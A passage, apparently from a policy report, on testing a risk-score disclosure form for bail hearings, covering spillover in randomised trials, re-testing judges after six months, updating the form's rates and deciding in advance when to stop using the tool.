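If the form passes, the court can try it in real hearings. Assigning individual hearings at random, as in Dane County, could hide part of the effect, because judges who see the form in some hearings may start asking about missed court dates in all of them. Green and Chen found similar spillover when participants' unaided estimates improved after they had seen the model's estimates in earlier cases. Assigning whole courtrooms or weeks at random would reduce the problem, but it would require a larger or longer trial.

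### Checking again after several months

A disclosure that works in the first week may stop working. Virginia's judges seemed to use their risk scores less over the years, and the scarcity effect suggests that people respond less to advice they see all the time. In the word puzzles, people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, had lower thresholds in the last 10 puzzles than in the first 10.

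After about six months, the researchers should therefore repeat the test on new cases with the same judges. They should include some cases without a score, to see whether the judges' own estimates have changed. If judges have begun to imitate the tool, their first estimates will have moved closer to the tool's, and the court will have lost some of the independent judgement that the hearing is supposed to provide.

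The rates on the form also need updating. Once defence lawyers know that a confirmed reason lowers the starting point from 41% to 18%, they will look for proof in more cases, including some with weaker excuses. The defendants with confirmed reasons will then be a different group, and more than 18% of them may miss a hearing.

Before the first test, the court should decide which results would lead it to rewrite the form, withhold the score in some cases or stop using the tool. In a policy brief on the proposed AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.
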